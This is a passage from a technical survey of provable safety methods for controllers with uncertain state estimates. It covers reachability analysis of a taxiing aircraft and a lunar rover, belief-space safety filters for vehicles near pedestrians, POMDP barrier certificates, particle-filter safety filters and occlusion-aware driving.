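Each grid state has its own range of actions, so the analysis never pairs a state with an action that the policy takes only in another state. Such pairings made the interval analysis of the robot beside the wall fail.

### An aircraft following a runway

The first case study is a camera-guided aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, similar to the one ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analysed. Its state consists of its sideways position $p$, its distance along the runway, and its heading $\theta$ relative to the centre line. A fixed formula sets the turning rate to $\tan(a\hat p + b\hat\theta)$, where $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ are the network's estimates, $a = -0.013$ and $b = -0.44$. The aircraft fails if it is 10 m or more from the centre line.

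This policy is simple enough for an exact solution. Over the relevant range, the tangent rises with its argument, so the most harmful errors lie at the ends of their permitted ranges. If $\beta_3$ is the component of $\nabla V$ for the heading, and $\bar e_p$ and $\bar e_\theta$ are the error limits, the worst errors are

$$e_p^* = -\mathrm{sign}(\beta_3 a)\,\bar e_p, \qquad e_\theta^* = -\mathrm{sign}(\beta_3 b)\,\bar e_\theta.$$

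(The paper misprints "sign" as "sin".) For example, when the aircraft is drifting towards the right-hand edge, the worst error makes it appear further left than it is, so it corrects too little.

Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from the flight simulator X-Plane and set limits wide enough to contain a chosen share of them. For each share, they computed the value function over 20 seconds on a grid of 101 points per variable, or about a million states. This took at most two seconds on one graphics card. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead is provably safe when the limits contain up to 99.68% of the observed errors.

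This percentage, like the chance of being safe at each step, does not apply to a whole run. If the camera delivered ten images a second and errors were independent, the chance that all 200 errors in a run stayed within the limits would be only about 53%. A single larger error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

### Tuning the steering gains

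Each analysis takes two seconds, so an engineer could test 900 pairs of $a$ and $b$ in half an hour and choose the pair with the largest worst-case margin. With limits that contain 99.7% of the errors, the original gains fail, but Lin and colleagues found others that keep the aircraft on the runway. They demonstrate only a small improvement in coverage, from 99.68% to 99.7%.

The failures of other gains help explain what makes a good pair. If the errors are constant, the aircraft settles where the commanded turn is zero, at

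$$p = -e_p - \frac{b}{a}\, e_\theta.$$

With the original gains, $b/a$ is about 34 m per radian, so a constant heading error of 5° shifts the aircraft's path by about 3 m. A stronger response to heading makes this shift larger. In one of the failing examples, which has a large heading gain, the aircraft appears aligned with the centre line while it drifts off course. A stronger response to sideways position reduces the shift, but it also makes the aircraft overcorrect when it misjudges its position, and in another failing example the aircraft leaves the runway as a result.

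### A rover driving in the dark

The second case study simulates a lunar rover inspired by Endurance, a NASA concept for a rover that would drive long distances at night. The rover moves at 1 m/s and tracks its own motion by comparing camera images. In the dark, its error limits grow by 0.1 m per second for each position coordinate and 0.02 radians per second for the heading. After five seconds, they are 0.5 m and 0.1 radians (about 6°). Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

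Lin and colleagues verified two controllers that steer the rover around obstacles. One is a conventional planner whose actions they stored on a grid, so they could find the worst error by enumeration. The other is a neural network trained to imitate the planner. It did not use reinforcement learning, but the analysis does not depend on how a network was trained. Using 100 points for each of the three state variables and for time gave 100 million combinations. Bounding the actions took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and computing the value function took 20 seconds more.

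The network's tube was larger than the planner's at every horizon up to five seconds. The difference comes from both real imitation errors and loose bounds on the network's actions, and the tube alone doesn't show how much each contributes. The exact calculation for the planner also produces, for any unsafe state, a sequence of estimation errors that leads to a collision, so an engineer can replay the failure.

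Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations of the planner from every grid state with randomly drawn errors and recorded the worst outcome. The results stabilised after 1,000 runs per state, but this method still classified many unsafe states as safe. Random errors tend to cancel if the simulator draws new ones at each step, whereas a collision may require errors in the same direction throughout. If each error is equally likely to be in either direction, the chance of 50 in a row in the dangerous direction is about one in $10^{15}$.

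Lin and colleagues also used the value function to decide when the rover should turn on its headlights. They first computed the tube for a rover with no estimation error, which represents driving with the lights always on. They then treated this tube as the failure set and calculated, for each state, how long the rover could drive in the dark before the growing error might take it into that set. The rover can look up this time while its lights are on, because the model then gives it an exact state estimate. In the simulations that had previously ended in collisions, the rover turned its lights on in time and stayed safe. It needed them slightly earlier with the neural network than with the planner.

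### Comparison with NNV 2.0

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues compare RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a widely used toolbox that propagates sets through neural controllers. Both tools analysed the same rover, with one round obstacle of radius 1 m, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and constant error limits of 0.5 m and 0.1 radians. NNV bounded the network's actions with star sets and the motion with zonotopes, and enclosed the result in a box after every step. The table gives the volume of the computed tube, in square metres times radians:

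| Horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

These are the states each tool could not certify. The whole state space measures about 1,257 in the same units, so at 2.5 seconds RoVer-CoRe certified about 91% of it and NNV about 71%. The ratio grows because of the wrapping effect. Without the boxes, NNV's tube was still about twice as large at one second, and longer horizons were infeasible because the number of sets grew exponentially.

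RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics card and NNV about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, so part of the difference may come from the hardware. The test also covers just one network and one obstacle, and it requires a backward tube, which NNV has to compute by running the dynamics in reverse. RoVer-CoRe has a clear advantage on this three-variable problem, but its grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, as a later section describes.

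A grid has an error of its own. The rover's grid points are up to 20 cm apart, and the solver only approximates the value function, so a state with a computed value just above zero may in fact be unsafe. If someone can prove that the computed value $\widehat V$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$\{\widehat V \le -\varepsilon\} \subseteq \{V \le 0\} \subseteq \{\widehat V \le \varepsilon\},$$

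and every state outside the largest set is safe. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, derive inner and outer sets of this kind for value functions that a program has learned instead of computing on a grid.

### The assumptions behind the proof

Lin and colleagues argue that assuming a bounded, additive error loses no generality, because the limits can always be wide enough to contain every error. But wider limits make the tube larger, and a missed pedestrian is as hard to cover with such limits as it was in forward analysis. The taxiing study also uses the same limits everywhere on the runway, even if the network is more accurate in some positions than in others. Its limits come from simulated images, so they may be too narrow for a real camera.

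The analysis allows the error to jump from one end of its range to the other at any instant. Real errors often change more slowly, so the tube may include failures that no real sensor would cause. The analysis also covers an error that stays the same for the whole run. Unlike the belief filter that counted the same missed detection several times, it does not assume that errors are independent.

The estimator in this model has no memory, and the policy receives an estimate of the state. But many reinforcement learning policies map images directly to actions or have a memory vector. An analyst could add the memory to the state, but each entry in the memory vector would add a dimension to the grid. Lin and colleagues leave more realistic models of cameras and estimators to future work.

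HJ reachability also requires known dynamics. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name this requirement and the heavy computation that grids require as the two main obstacles to using HJ reachability in reinforcement learning. RoVer-CoRe can represent modelling errors as a bounded disturbance, but neither case study includes one. Their proofs therefore don't cover wind gusts on the runway or wheel slip in lunar dust.

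### Choosing actions from an estimate

RoVer-CoRe can compare finished policies, but it can't compute the best action for a controller that has only an estimate of the state. Lin and colleagues leave that problem open because it changes the structure of the game and requires a different value function.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) offers a partial solution with a safety filter for systems whose camera images an attacker may alter slightly. The filter uses the standard value function, computed for exact states. At each step, a neural network verifier finds all states that could have produced the current image, given limits on the attack and on the estimator's normal error. The filter accepts the proposed action if that action keeps the value at or above zero for every such state and every disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the action with the best worst-case value.

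In a simulation, an attack steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but the filtered aircraft stayed on. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute, fast enough for ten control decisions a second. The proof covers systems with a single control input and requires the set of possible states to be small. Near the edge of the safe region, one direction of control must also be safe for all of those states. An aircraft near the right-hand edge of a runway meets this condition because steering left helps whatever its exact position.

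No single control is safe for the drone in front of the board, because one possible position requires a swerve to the right and the other a swerve to the left. By then, no filter can guarantee safety. The controller would have had to start turning earlier or move to where it could measure its position better, and planning for this requires a value function that takes the uncertainty as an input.

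## Reachability over physical states and beliefs together

The usual way to make a value function account for uncertainty is to include the belief in the state. Let $x$ be the physical state, $b$ the belief and $y$ an observation. The joint state is $z = (x, b)$, so $z$ no longer stands for an observation here. It changes according to

$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t, u_t, o_t) = \big( f(x_t, u_t, o_t),\; f_L(b_t, y_t) \big),$$

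where $u$ is the controller's action, $o$ the action of another road user, $f$ the physical dynamics and $f_L$ the rule that updates the belief, such as Bayes' rule. The failure set still depends only on $x$, but the same $x$ can now be safe with one belief and unsafe with another.

Suppose the drone in front of the board, from the earlier example, can move sideways as fast as it flies forwards and is known only to be within 0.2 m of the board's centre line. Without more information, it must choose a side at least 0.7 m before the board, because it may start 0.2 m on the wrong side of the centre and have to clear an edge 0.5 m beyond the centre. Now suppose a floor marker 0.6 m before the board will show the drone's exact position. At 0.65 m from the board, an analysis that holds the uncertainty fixed finds no safe action. The joint analysis finds that the drone can safely fly straight to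 the marker, read its position and swerve towards the nearer edge, which is at most 0.5 m away.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deception Game* that all earlier provably safe schemes for robots among people held the uncertainty fixed in this way. Such schemes are often too cautious because they ignore what the robot will soon learn. But a proof that depends on future information fails if the information does not arrive, for instance if the drone's camera misses the marker.

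### The belief-space safety filter

*Deception Game* introduced a safety filter that works on the joint state, and Hu later developed a way to certify it. In Hu's version the vehicle observes all physical positions exactly. What it cannot observe is the other person's type $\theta$, such as "pedestrian" or "Segway rider". Each type has a known set $\mathcal{U}_\theta$ of possible movements, and the filter guards only against types whose probability reaches a threshold $\epsilon_\theta$:

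$$\widehat{\mathcal{U}}(z) = \bigcup_{\theta:\, b(\theta) \ge \epsilon_\theta} \mathcal{U}_\theta(x).$$

The value function satisfies a discrete-time version of the Isaacs equation,

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ l(x),\; \max_{u} \min_{o \in \widehat{\mathcal{U}}(z)} V\big(F(z,u,o)\big) \Big\},$$

where $l(x)$ is the margin to the failure set. The opponent's movement now has two effects, because it changes both the distance to the vehicle and the vehicle's belief, which determines the movements the filter will guard against next. The vehicle can likewise choose actions that lead the other person to reveal their type.

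In the main test system, the joint state has 18 variables: five for the car, two for the person's position, two for the probabilities that the person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and nine for the probabilities of nine destinations. Along one axis, a pedestrian moves at up to 2 m/s in either direction, while a Segway rider moves at up to 8 m/s in one direction. If the threshold is 0.2 and the belief in "Segway rider" is 0.15, the filter excludes that type. The top speed it allows for then falls from 8 to 2 m/s, which reduces the distance over half a second from 4 m to 1 m.

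If the belief in "Segway rider" rises back to 0.2, the 8 m/s limit applies again immediately. The value function already accounts for this because the belief update is part of the dynamics. With a threshold of zero, the filter always guards against every type.

A Segway rider can accelerate regardless of what the car believes. The proof therefore assumes that, at every step, the person's movement is possible for at least one type that is above its threshold. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. If it holds and $V$ is exact, the car can stay safe starting from any joint state with $V(z) \ge 0$.

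### Tests with exact and learned value functions

Hu and colleagues computed $V$ accurately on a grid for a simplified five-variable system. They compared the resulting policy with three others in 1,000 random trials each. An optimistic policy assumes the most likely type is the true one, a contingency policy ignores types that are currently unlikely, and a robust policy guards against all types and never learns. The table also includes a second opponent, which violated the inference hypothesis by using movements of types with a probability as low as 0.05, below the threshold of 0.2.

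| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Mean time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11.0% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Belief-space | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

The belief-space policy was as safe as the robust one and about a quarter faster when the hypothesis held. When the hypothesis was wrong, it failed about as often as the contingency policy, with 33 and 37 failures in 1,000 trials, a difference too small to show that either was safer. A threshold of 0.05 would have covered the second opponent too, but would have made the policy slower.

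Grids are not practical for more than about seven variables, and this system has 18. Hu therefore used reinforcement learning against a simulated adversary to train two networks, one for $V$ and one for a fallback policy. The filter allows the car's intended action if the value after that action is at least $\delta$, and otherwise applies the fallback. In 1,000 trials against a trained adversary, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and finished its task in time in 99.8%. With a filter trained in the same way on the physical state alone, it stayed safe in 77.7% and finished in time in 37.6%.

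The second filter's poor safety record is surprising, because it guards against every type, and the policy that did so in the exact test never failed. Much of the gap probably comes from training error and from trials that began outside that filter's smaller safe set. The result is good evidence about these two trained filters, but it doesn't show that ignoring beliefs is inherently less safe.

### Ambiguous movements and discarded hypotheses

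One way an opponent can exploit the belief update is to move at a speed that fits both types equally well. The update compares the opponent's velocity with the middle of each type's range, which is 0 m/s for a pedestrian and 4 m/s for a Segway rider. An opponent moving at 2 m/s in the Segway's direction is equally far from both, so if the update assumes the same spread for both types, the belief never changes. Both types stay above the threshold, and the car has to allow for 8 m/s throughout. This slows the car down but doesn't invalidate the proof.

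Discarding the true type is more dangerous. Suppose the filter assumes a standard deviation of 4 m/s (an invented figure) and a Segway rider stands still. Each observation multiplies the odds of "Segway rider" by $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, so from even odds the belief falls to 0.38, then 0.27, and drops below the threshold at 0.18. If the rider then sets off at 8 m/s, one observation restores the belief to 0.50, so the filter has wrongly excluded the true type for one step.

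But if the rider had stood still for 30 observations, the filter would need ten observations at 8 m/s before it took the Segway into account again. At ten observations a second, the rider covers 8 m in that time, while the filter allows for only 2 m. The designer can shorten this delay by keeping every probability from falling too low, but then the filter is slower to discard types that are wrong.

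### Certifying the filter with sampled runs

Neither the inference nor a trained value function is reliable enough for the proof to apply directly, so Hu tests the complete system statistically. The method comes from Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, who applied it to learned value functions over physical states. It draws $N$ independent starting points from the learned safe set $\{z : V(z) \ge \delta\}$, simulates a run from each and counts the $k$ runs that enter the failure set. If

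$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta,$$

then, with confidence at least $1-\beta$, at most a share $\epsilon$ of runs from this set are unsafe.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate is $\epsilon$. With no failures, it reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N$. Showing with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of runs are unsafe then requires $0.99^N \le 0.001$, which takes 688 runs. If one run fails, the same claim takes 920 runs. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so the method needs no more runs for 18 variables than for two. A run counts as unsafe if it is in the failure set at any moment, so the bound covers each run as a whole.

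Hu simulated 20,000 ten-second runs with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10^{-5}$. The filter failed in 438 of them, which certifies that at least 97.34% of runs are safe. The inference hypothesis did not hold in 475 runs, and 338 of these (71%) ended in failure. The other 19,525 runs had 100 failures, or about 0.5%.

### Certifying only where inference is reliable

Raising $\delta$ is the standard way to certify a higher safety level, but it shrinks the safe set everywhere, including where the filter works well. Hu's alternative removes the starting points from which inference is likely to fail. A classifier trained on a million simulated starting points predicts from the initial joint state whether the inference hypothesis will hold for the whole run. The points in the safe set that the classifier accepts form the trusted inference region. The car uses the filter only if the joint state is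 inside this region at the start of an encounter. Otherwise, it hands control to a human driver or a more cautious filter.

The classifier can make mistakes without invalidating the certificate, because the sampled runs start from the region it actually accepts. With the same $\delta$, $\beta$ and number of runs, failures fell from 438 to 107, so the certified safety level rose from 97.34% to 99.21%.

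This improvement comes from rejecting some encounters. On a separate test set, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starting points, and the certificate does not cover what happens from those points. Hu therefore compared the two methods at equal certified safety and found that the standard method had to reject far more starting points. Raising $\delta$ to 0.7 increased the standard method's certified safety to only 98.7%.

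Failures in runs with correct inference fell from 100 to six, which doesn't fit Hu's explanation, because the classifier is meant to remove only incorrect inference. The classifier may also reject starting points that are dangerous for other reasons.

The certificate holds for the distribution of starting points and the one opponent used in the simulations. Hu expects, from experience rather than a proof, that less aggressive opponents would cause no more failures. A real person who waits at the kerb and then runs could mislead the belief update in a way the trained adversary did not learn. Even against the simulated opponent, a failure rate of 0.79% would mean one failure in about 127 encounters.

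### Barrier certificates for finite POMDPs

In a finite POMDP, it is possible to prove a limit on the belief for every sequence of observations, without sampling. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, treat the belief itself as the moving state, with the actions switching between different update rules. The requirement is that after $\tau$ steps the belief gives the unsafe states a total probability of at most $\lambda$. A barrier certificate is a function $B(t,b)$ that

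- is negative at the initial belief;
- never increases when the belief is updated, whatever the action and observation;
- is positive at step $\tau$ for every belief that breaks the limit.

Since $B$ starts below zero and cannot rise, the belief cannot break the limit at step $\tau$. The proof covers every policy, and a version for one fixed policy only has to check the actions that policy takes.

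Consider a robot that observes nothing and slips into a hazard with probability 0.01 at each step, with no way out. If $p$ is the probability that it is in the hazard, each step changes $p$ to $p + 0.01(1-p)$. The function

$$B(t,p) = p - 0.01t - 0.001$$

starts at $-0.001$ and changes by $-0.01p$ per step, so it never rises. After ten steps it is positive whenever $p > 0.101$, which proves that $p$ is at most 0.101. The exact value is 0.096, but the proof didn't require computing it.

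The requirement is stricter than a limit on the probability of failure, because it must hold after every possible observation. If the robot had a bump sensor that always registered the hazard, a bump would raise $p$ to 1, so no certificate could exist for any limit below 1, even though the sensor would not make the robot more likely to end up in the hazard.

Ahmadi and colleagues search for $B$ among polynomials. The belief update is a ratio of two linear functions, so after multiplying out the denominators, each condition requires some polynomial to be nonnegative. A sum of squares is always nonnegative, and convex optimisation can search for polynomials of this form. *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) applies barrier certificates to models whose transition probabilities are themselves uncertain.

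A related method uses a Lyapunov function $V(b)$ to enclose all reachable beliefs in a set $\{b : V(b) \le 1\}$. The theorem requires $V$ to strictly decrease at every update from a belief in the set. No continuous function can satisfy this condition, because $V$ cannot decrease from the belief where it is smallest. The proof only requires that $V$ never increase, and Ahmadi and colleagues impose this weaker condition in the optimisation problem they solve in their example.

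In that example, a broadcaster schedules advertisements for a viewer whose interest is low, medium or high, and infers the interest from the number of likes. Ahmadi and colleagues found polynomials of degree three that show the broadcaster can never become certain that interest is high. Polynomials of degree one could not settle the question. The belief support gives the same answer immediately, because every transition and observation in this model has positive probability, so no level of interest ever drops out of the support. The polynomials also give a boundary that shows how close to certainty the belief can come.

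The second example has 16 states and compares two algorithms that teach a learner to reach a target cell on a grid. The certificates prove that the belief in the target is high enough after a given number of lessons. For one target, the search certified a belief of at least 0.8 after six lessons with the better algorithm and only after 11 with the weaker one. For another target, the better algorithm needed nine lessons, and the search found no certificate for the weaker one. That doesn't prove that the weaker algorithm fails, because the search covered only polynomials of degree two. Neither example involves physical safety.

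### Protecting thousands of particles

In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova apply barrier and Lyapunov functions to continuous positions and represent the belief with a particle filter. The belief state is the list of all particles, which can contain more than 10,000 numbers. They build a controller from three parts rather than verifying a finished policy. A reference controller steers toward the goal as if the mean of the particles were the true position, a second controller gathers information, and a safety filter corrects the result.

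The safety filter records each particle's smallest margin to the failure set since the last measurement. With $N$ particles and a permitted risk of $\bar\delta$ between measurements, it selects the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\bar\delta) \rceil$ particles with the largest margins, which is 7,201 of 8,000 particles at a risk of 10%. It then finds the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps every selected particle out of the failure set. By conformal prediction, the true state also stays out of the failure set until the next measurement with probability at least $1-\bar\delta$.

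For a run with $M$ measurements, Vahs and colleagues give the bound

$$\Pr(\text{safe throughout}) \ge (1-\bar\delta)^M.$$

With a 99% guarantee per interval, the guarantee over 50 measurements is about 61%. Multiplying the per-interval guarantees also requires each one to hold given that the earlier intervals were safe. Without that condition, the guarantee is only $1 - M\bar\delta$, which is 50% here. A 99% guarantee over 50 measurements would require a risk of about 0.0002 per interval and about 5,000 particles.

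The guarantee also requires that the particles be independent samples from the true belief, which holds only approximately for a particle filter with finitely many particles, and that the safety filter always be able to find a safe correction. A measurement must also never turn an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Vahs and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests, but a surprising measurement can cause it, such as when a detector suddenly reports a pedestrian whose presence was very unlikely under the belief.

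The information-gathering controller uses a function $W$ that is positive while the robot's position is too uncertain. It picks the action closest to the reference controller's choice among those that reduce $W$ enough on average. Vahs and colleagues prove that the negative of an optimal reinforcement learning value function has the required properties within a certain range of values, but the networks they train only approximate that function. In a test with two particles, $W$ fell as required at 98% of the sampled beliefs, although all the runs still reached the goal.

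They ran 100 simulations of each of two tasks. In one, a robot on a line gets its best measurements right beside the area it must avoid. In the other, a robot on a plane measures only its distance from an antenna. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without entering the forbidden area:

| Controller | Line | Antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Reference and safety filter | 0.51 | 0.05 |
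| Reference and information gathering | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| All three parts | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Best tree-search planner | 0.56 | 0.00 |

On the line, the robot without a filter almost always gathered information by driving into the forbidden area. The antenna robot with the filter but no information gathering stayed safe but usually got stuck. The tree-search planners scored low partly because they optimised a different objective, a reward for being near the goal with a limit on expected cost.

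In a third task, a robot finds its position only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues allowed a 10% risk per interval because the robot would not move under a stricter limit. Over ten seconds with five measurements a second, the bound guarantees only about a 0.5% probability of a safe run. In the simulations, 97% of runs stayed safe when the robot gathered information early, and 87% to 91% when it took shorter routes. The evidence for safety in this task therefore comes from the simulations rather than the bound.

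The controller also ran on a floating robot that simulates weightlessness in two dimensions and detects walls by impact. The safety filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles, and the robot passed through a narrow corridor after one bump had reduced its uncertainty. Its velocity estimate came from a motion-capture system with added noise, so the robot wasn't navigating by impacts alone.

### Safety values for an unknown task

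In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a family of related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The hidden quantity is the task itself, which stays fixed during a run. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, define the value of a joint state as the highest achievable probability of never violating the safety constraint. With $g = 1$ in safe states and $g = 0$ in unsafe ones, it satisfies a safety Bellman equation,

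$$Q(z,u) = g(z) \sum_{y} \Pr(y \mid z,u)\, V(z_y), \qquad V(z) = \max_u Q(z,u),$$

where $z_y$ is the joint state after observation $y$. Hu's recursion takes the worst movement of the opponent, whereas this one averages over observations.

Suppose a car is approaching a bend too fast for an icy road, and the probability of ice is 0.1. Driving into the bend without braking has a value of 0.9. If the car can first brake lightly to test its grip and still have room to slow down on ice, the value is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1$. The equation therefore gives a higher value to gathering information, without a separate reward for it.

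A value of zero everywhere also solves the equation, so Li and colleagues introduce a discount factor $\gamma$, equivalent to ending the run after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The discounted equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. For any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but for smaller $\gamma$ it can be misleading. For example, a policy that fails with probability 0.001 at every step is certain to fail eventually, so its true value is zero, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ its discounted value is about 0.91.

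The theorems assume an exact belief and an exact value function. The practical algorithm instead uses networks that come with no guarantees. One summarizes recent experience to replace the belief, and another estimates the safety value. When the estimate for a proposed action is too low, a separate safety policy chooses the action.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, with a speed limit as the safety constraint. In one benchmark, the runner had to discover whether to go forwards or backwards, with a limit of 6. In the other, it had to discover a target speed between 0 and 3 while staying below 1.5, with 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. Over three training runs, the algorithm kept violations near zero, while a standard method without a safety mechanism often violated the limit. Adding a penalty on expected cost to the standard method reduced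 its violations but did not bring them close to zero.

In both benchmarks, however, the hidden task affects only the reward. The speed limit and the runner's dynamics are the same in every task, so the true safety value does not depend on the belief. The experiments show that the algorithm can pursue an unknown goal within a known limit. Testing the benefit of the joint state would require tasks whose dangers differ, such as driving on roads with different amounts of grip.

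## Road users hidden from view

A car cannot sense a road user behind a building or a parked van, but it can work out where that road user might be and how soon they could be in its way. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collision reports from 2023 and 2024 involving driverless Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a city bus had hidden the other car in one collision and a delivery truck had hidden a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV had hidden a car turning left. *I Know You Can't See Me* (Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) quotes a US crash survey in which 7.8% of intersection collisions resulted from a human driver's decision to turn with an obstructed view.

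### From the edge of view to a reachable set

The set-based approach assumes that every hidden position may contain a road user. Orzechowski and colleagues gave it a practical form for intersections in 2018:

1. Compute the area that the sensors can see, and find where its border crosses a lane on the map.
2. Discard crossings that cannot matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route.
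3. At each remaining crossing, place a virtual vehicle. It may be anywhere along that piece of the border, have any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit, and deviate in heading by up to 22.5°.
4. Compute all the ground that this vehicle could cover during each later time step.
5. Accept a manoeuvre only if the car can follow its first part and then a fallback, usually braking, without touching any of that ground.

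One virtual vehicle per crossing is enough, because a vehicle further back in the same lane would arrive later. Orzechowski and colleagues combine two bounds to compute the positions it could reach. First, if no vehicle can accelerate, brake or swerve at more than $a_{\max}$, then after $t$ seconds it is within $\tfrac12 a_{\max}t^2$ of where it would have been at constant velocity. Second, it cannot have travelled further along its lane than its top speed allows. With $a_{\max} = 10$ m/s² and a top speed of 15.4 m/s, the first bound allows up to 20.4 m of travel in one second, and the second only 15.4 m. The method keeps only the positions that satisfy both bounds.

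This set omits some dangers. Orzechowski and colleagues discard lanes without right of way, so the set does not include a hidden driver who ignores a give-way sign. It also excludes a child running out between parked cars, because the virtual vehicles follow lanes.

### Sight distance and speed

For an obstacle standing just beyond the visible area, the check reduces to a speed limit. A car with response time $\rho$ and braking deceleration $a$ can stop within a clear distance $d$ if

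$$\rho v + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{\max} = -a\rho + \sqrt{a^2\rho^2 + 2ad}.$$

With 20 m of clear view, a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the highest safe speed is $-3 + \sqrt{249} \approx 12.8$ m/s, or 46 km/h. With 10 m of clear view it is 8.4 m/s (30 km/h), and with 5 m it is 5.3 m/s (19 km/h). If the hidden road user may be coming towards the car, the safe speed is lower, because that road user's movement uses up part of the distance.

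At a crossing, it also matters when a hidden car could arrive. Suppose that the nearest hidden position on the other road is 30 m from the crossing point, and that a car there may be travelling at up to 14 m/s. It could arrive after $30/14 \approx 2.1$ s. The automated car is 4.5 m long and 3 m from the other lane, which is 4 m wide, so it must travel 11.5 m to get clear. By the formula above, it can still stop before the lane from a speed of up to 3.7 m/s. If it instead accelerates from 3.7 m/s at 2 m/s², it clears the lane in 2.0 s, just before the hidden car could arrive. But if the hidden car may be going 10% faster than 14 m/s, it could arrive after 1.9 s, and the check must reject the manoeuvre.

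Without a limit on the hidden car's speed, the check would reject every such manoeuvre. A car 100 m away could arrive in two seconds at 50 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that assuming the worst possible speed at every hidden position leads to over-defensive driving. They define the exposure time as the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight between two vehicles. If the situation is already dangerous at that moment, their model takes into account whether the other vehicle's speed was unreasonable.

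### Three intersections in simulation

Orzechowski and colleagues tested their method on three simulated intersections based on real ones in Germany. The car had perfect perception up to 50 m wherever nothing blocked its view. Its target speed was 9 m/s. It repeated the check every tenth of a second and used a fallback that braked at 4 m/s².

At a T-junction, a container hid the main road until the car was about 2 m from merging. A planner that considered only visible vehicles kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, then detected another car approaching and braked as hard as it could, too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. When the analysis included the virtual vehicle, the car slowed earlier and stopped to give way. If the road had been empty, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

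At a crossroads where a house blocked the view, the car slowed considerably, although no other vehicle was there. Orzechowski and colleagues consider this appropriate, since the real intersection has traffic lights. In a third test, a passing vehicle blocked the view of a lane, and the car slowed even more. The car had seen part of this lane empty a moment earlier, but the method does not use past observations. Each test was a single simulation, so the results illustrate the method but do not measure how often it succeeds.

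### Remembering which areas were empty

A car that remembers its earlier view can rule out many hidden positions. Let $H_t$ be the set of possible states of hidden road users and $S_t$ the states of the visible ones. The update in Nyberg and colleagues' planner amounts to

$$H_{t+1} = \mathrm{Reach}(H_t \cup S_t) \setminus \mathrm{View}_{t+1},$$

where $\mathrm{Reach}$ gives every state that these road users could be in one step later, and $\mathrm{View}_{t+1}$ contains the states that the car would see. Visible road users belong in the formula because they can move out of sight.

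Suppose the car sees 60 m of empty lane up to the crossing, and then a bus stops and hides everything more than 30 m away. Without memory, a hidden car may already be 30 m away and could arrive in 2.1 s. With memory, any hidden car must have been at least 60 m away when the bus blocked the view. One second later, it is still at least 46 m away and needs at least another 3.3 s to arrive. The advantage disappears 2.1 s after the bus blocks the view, when a car could have travelled from 60 m to 30 m away. The calculation assumes that no side road or driveway joins the hidden stretch.

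Past observations can also tighten the bound on a hidden vehicle's speed. Suppose a lorry has hidden 10 m of lane for at least two seconds, and nothing has entered or left that stretch. A car 4.5 m long has only 5.5 m of room there, so if it accelerates at no more than 3 m/s², it can emerge at no more than 5.7 m/s, instead of 14 m/s. According to *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021), Neel and Saripalli had already used successive observations to tighten such bounds.

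Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, measured the effect of memory on eight scenes from Waymo's public driving data. They sampled possible hidden road users, each with a position, a speed and a past trajectory, and discarded those that would have passed through space the car had observed to be empty. Using the previous 20 frames instead of one removed a further 18% of the sampled hidden vehicles and 22% of the sampled hidden pedestrians. Because the method relies on sampling, the remaining set is not guaranteed to cover every possible hidden road user.

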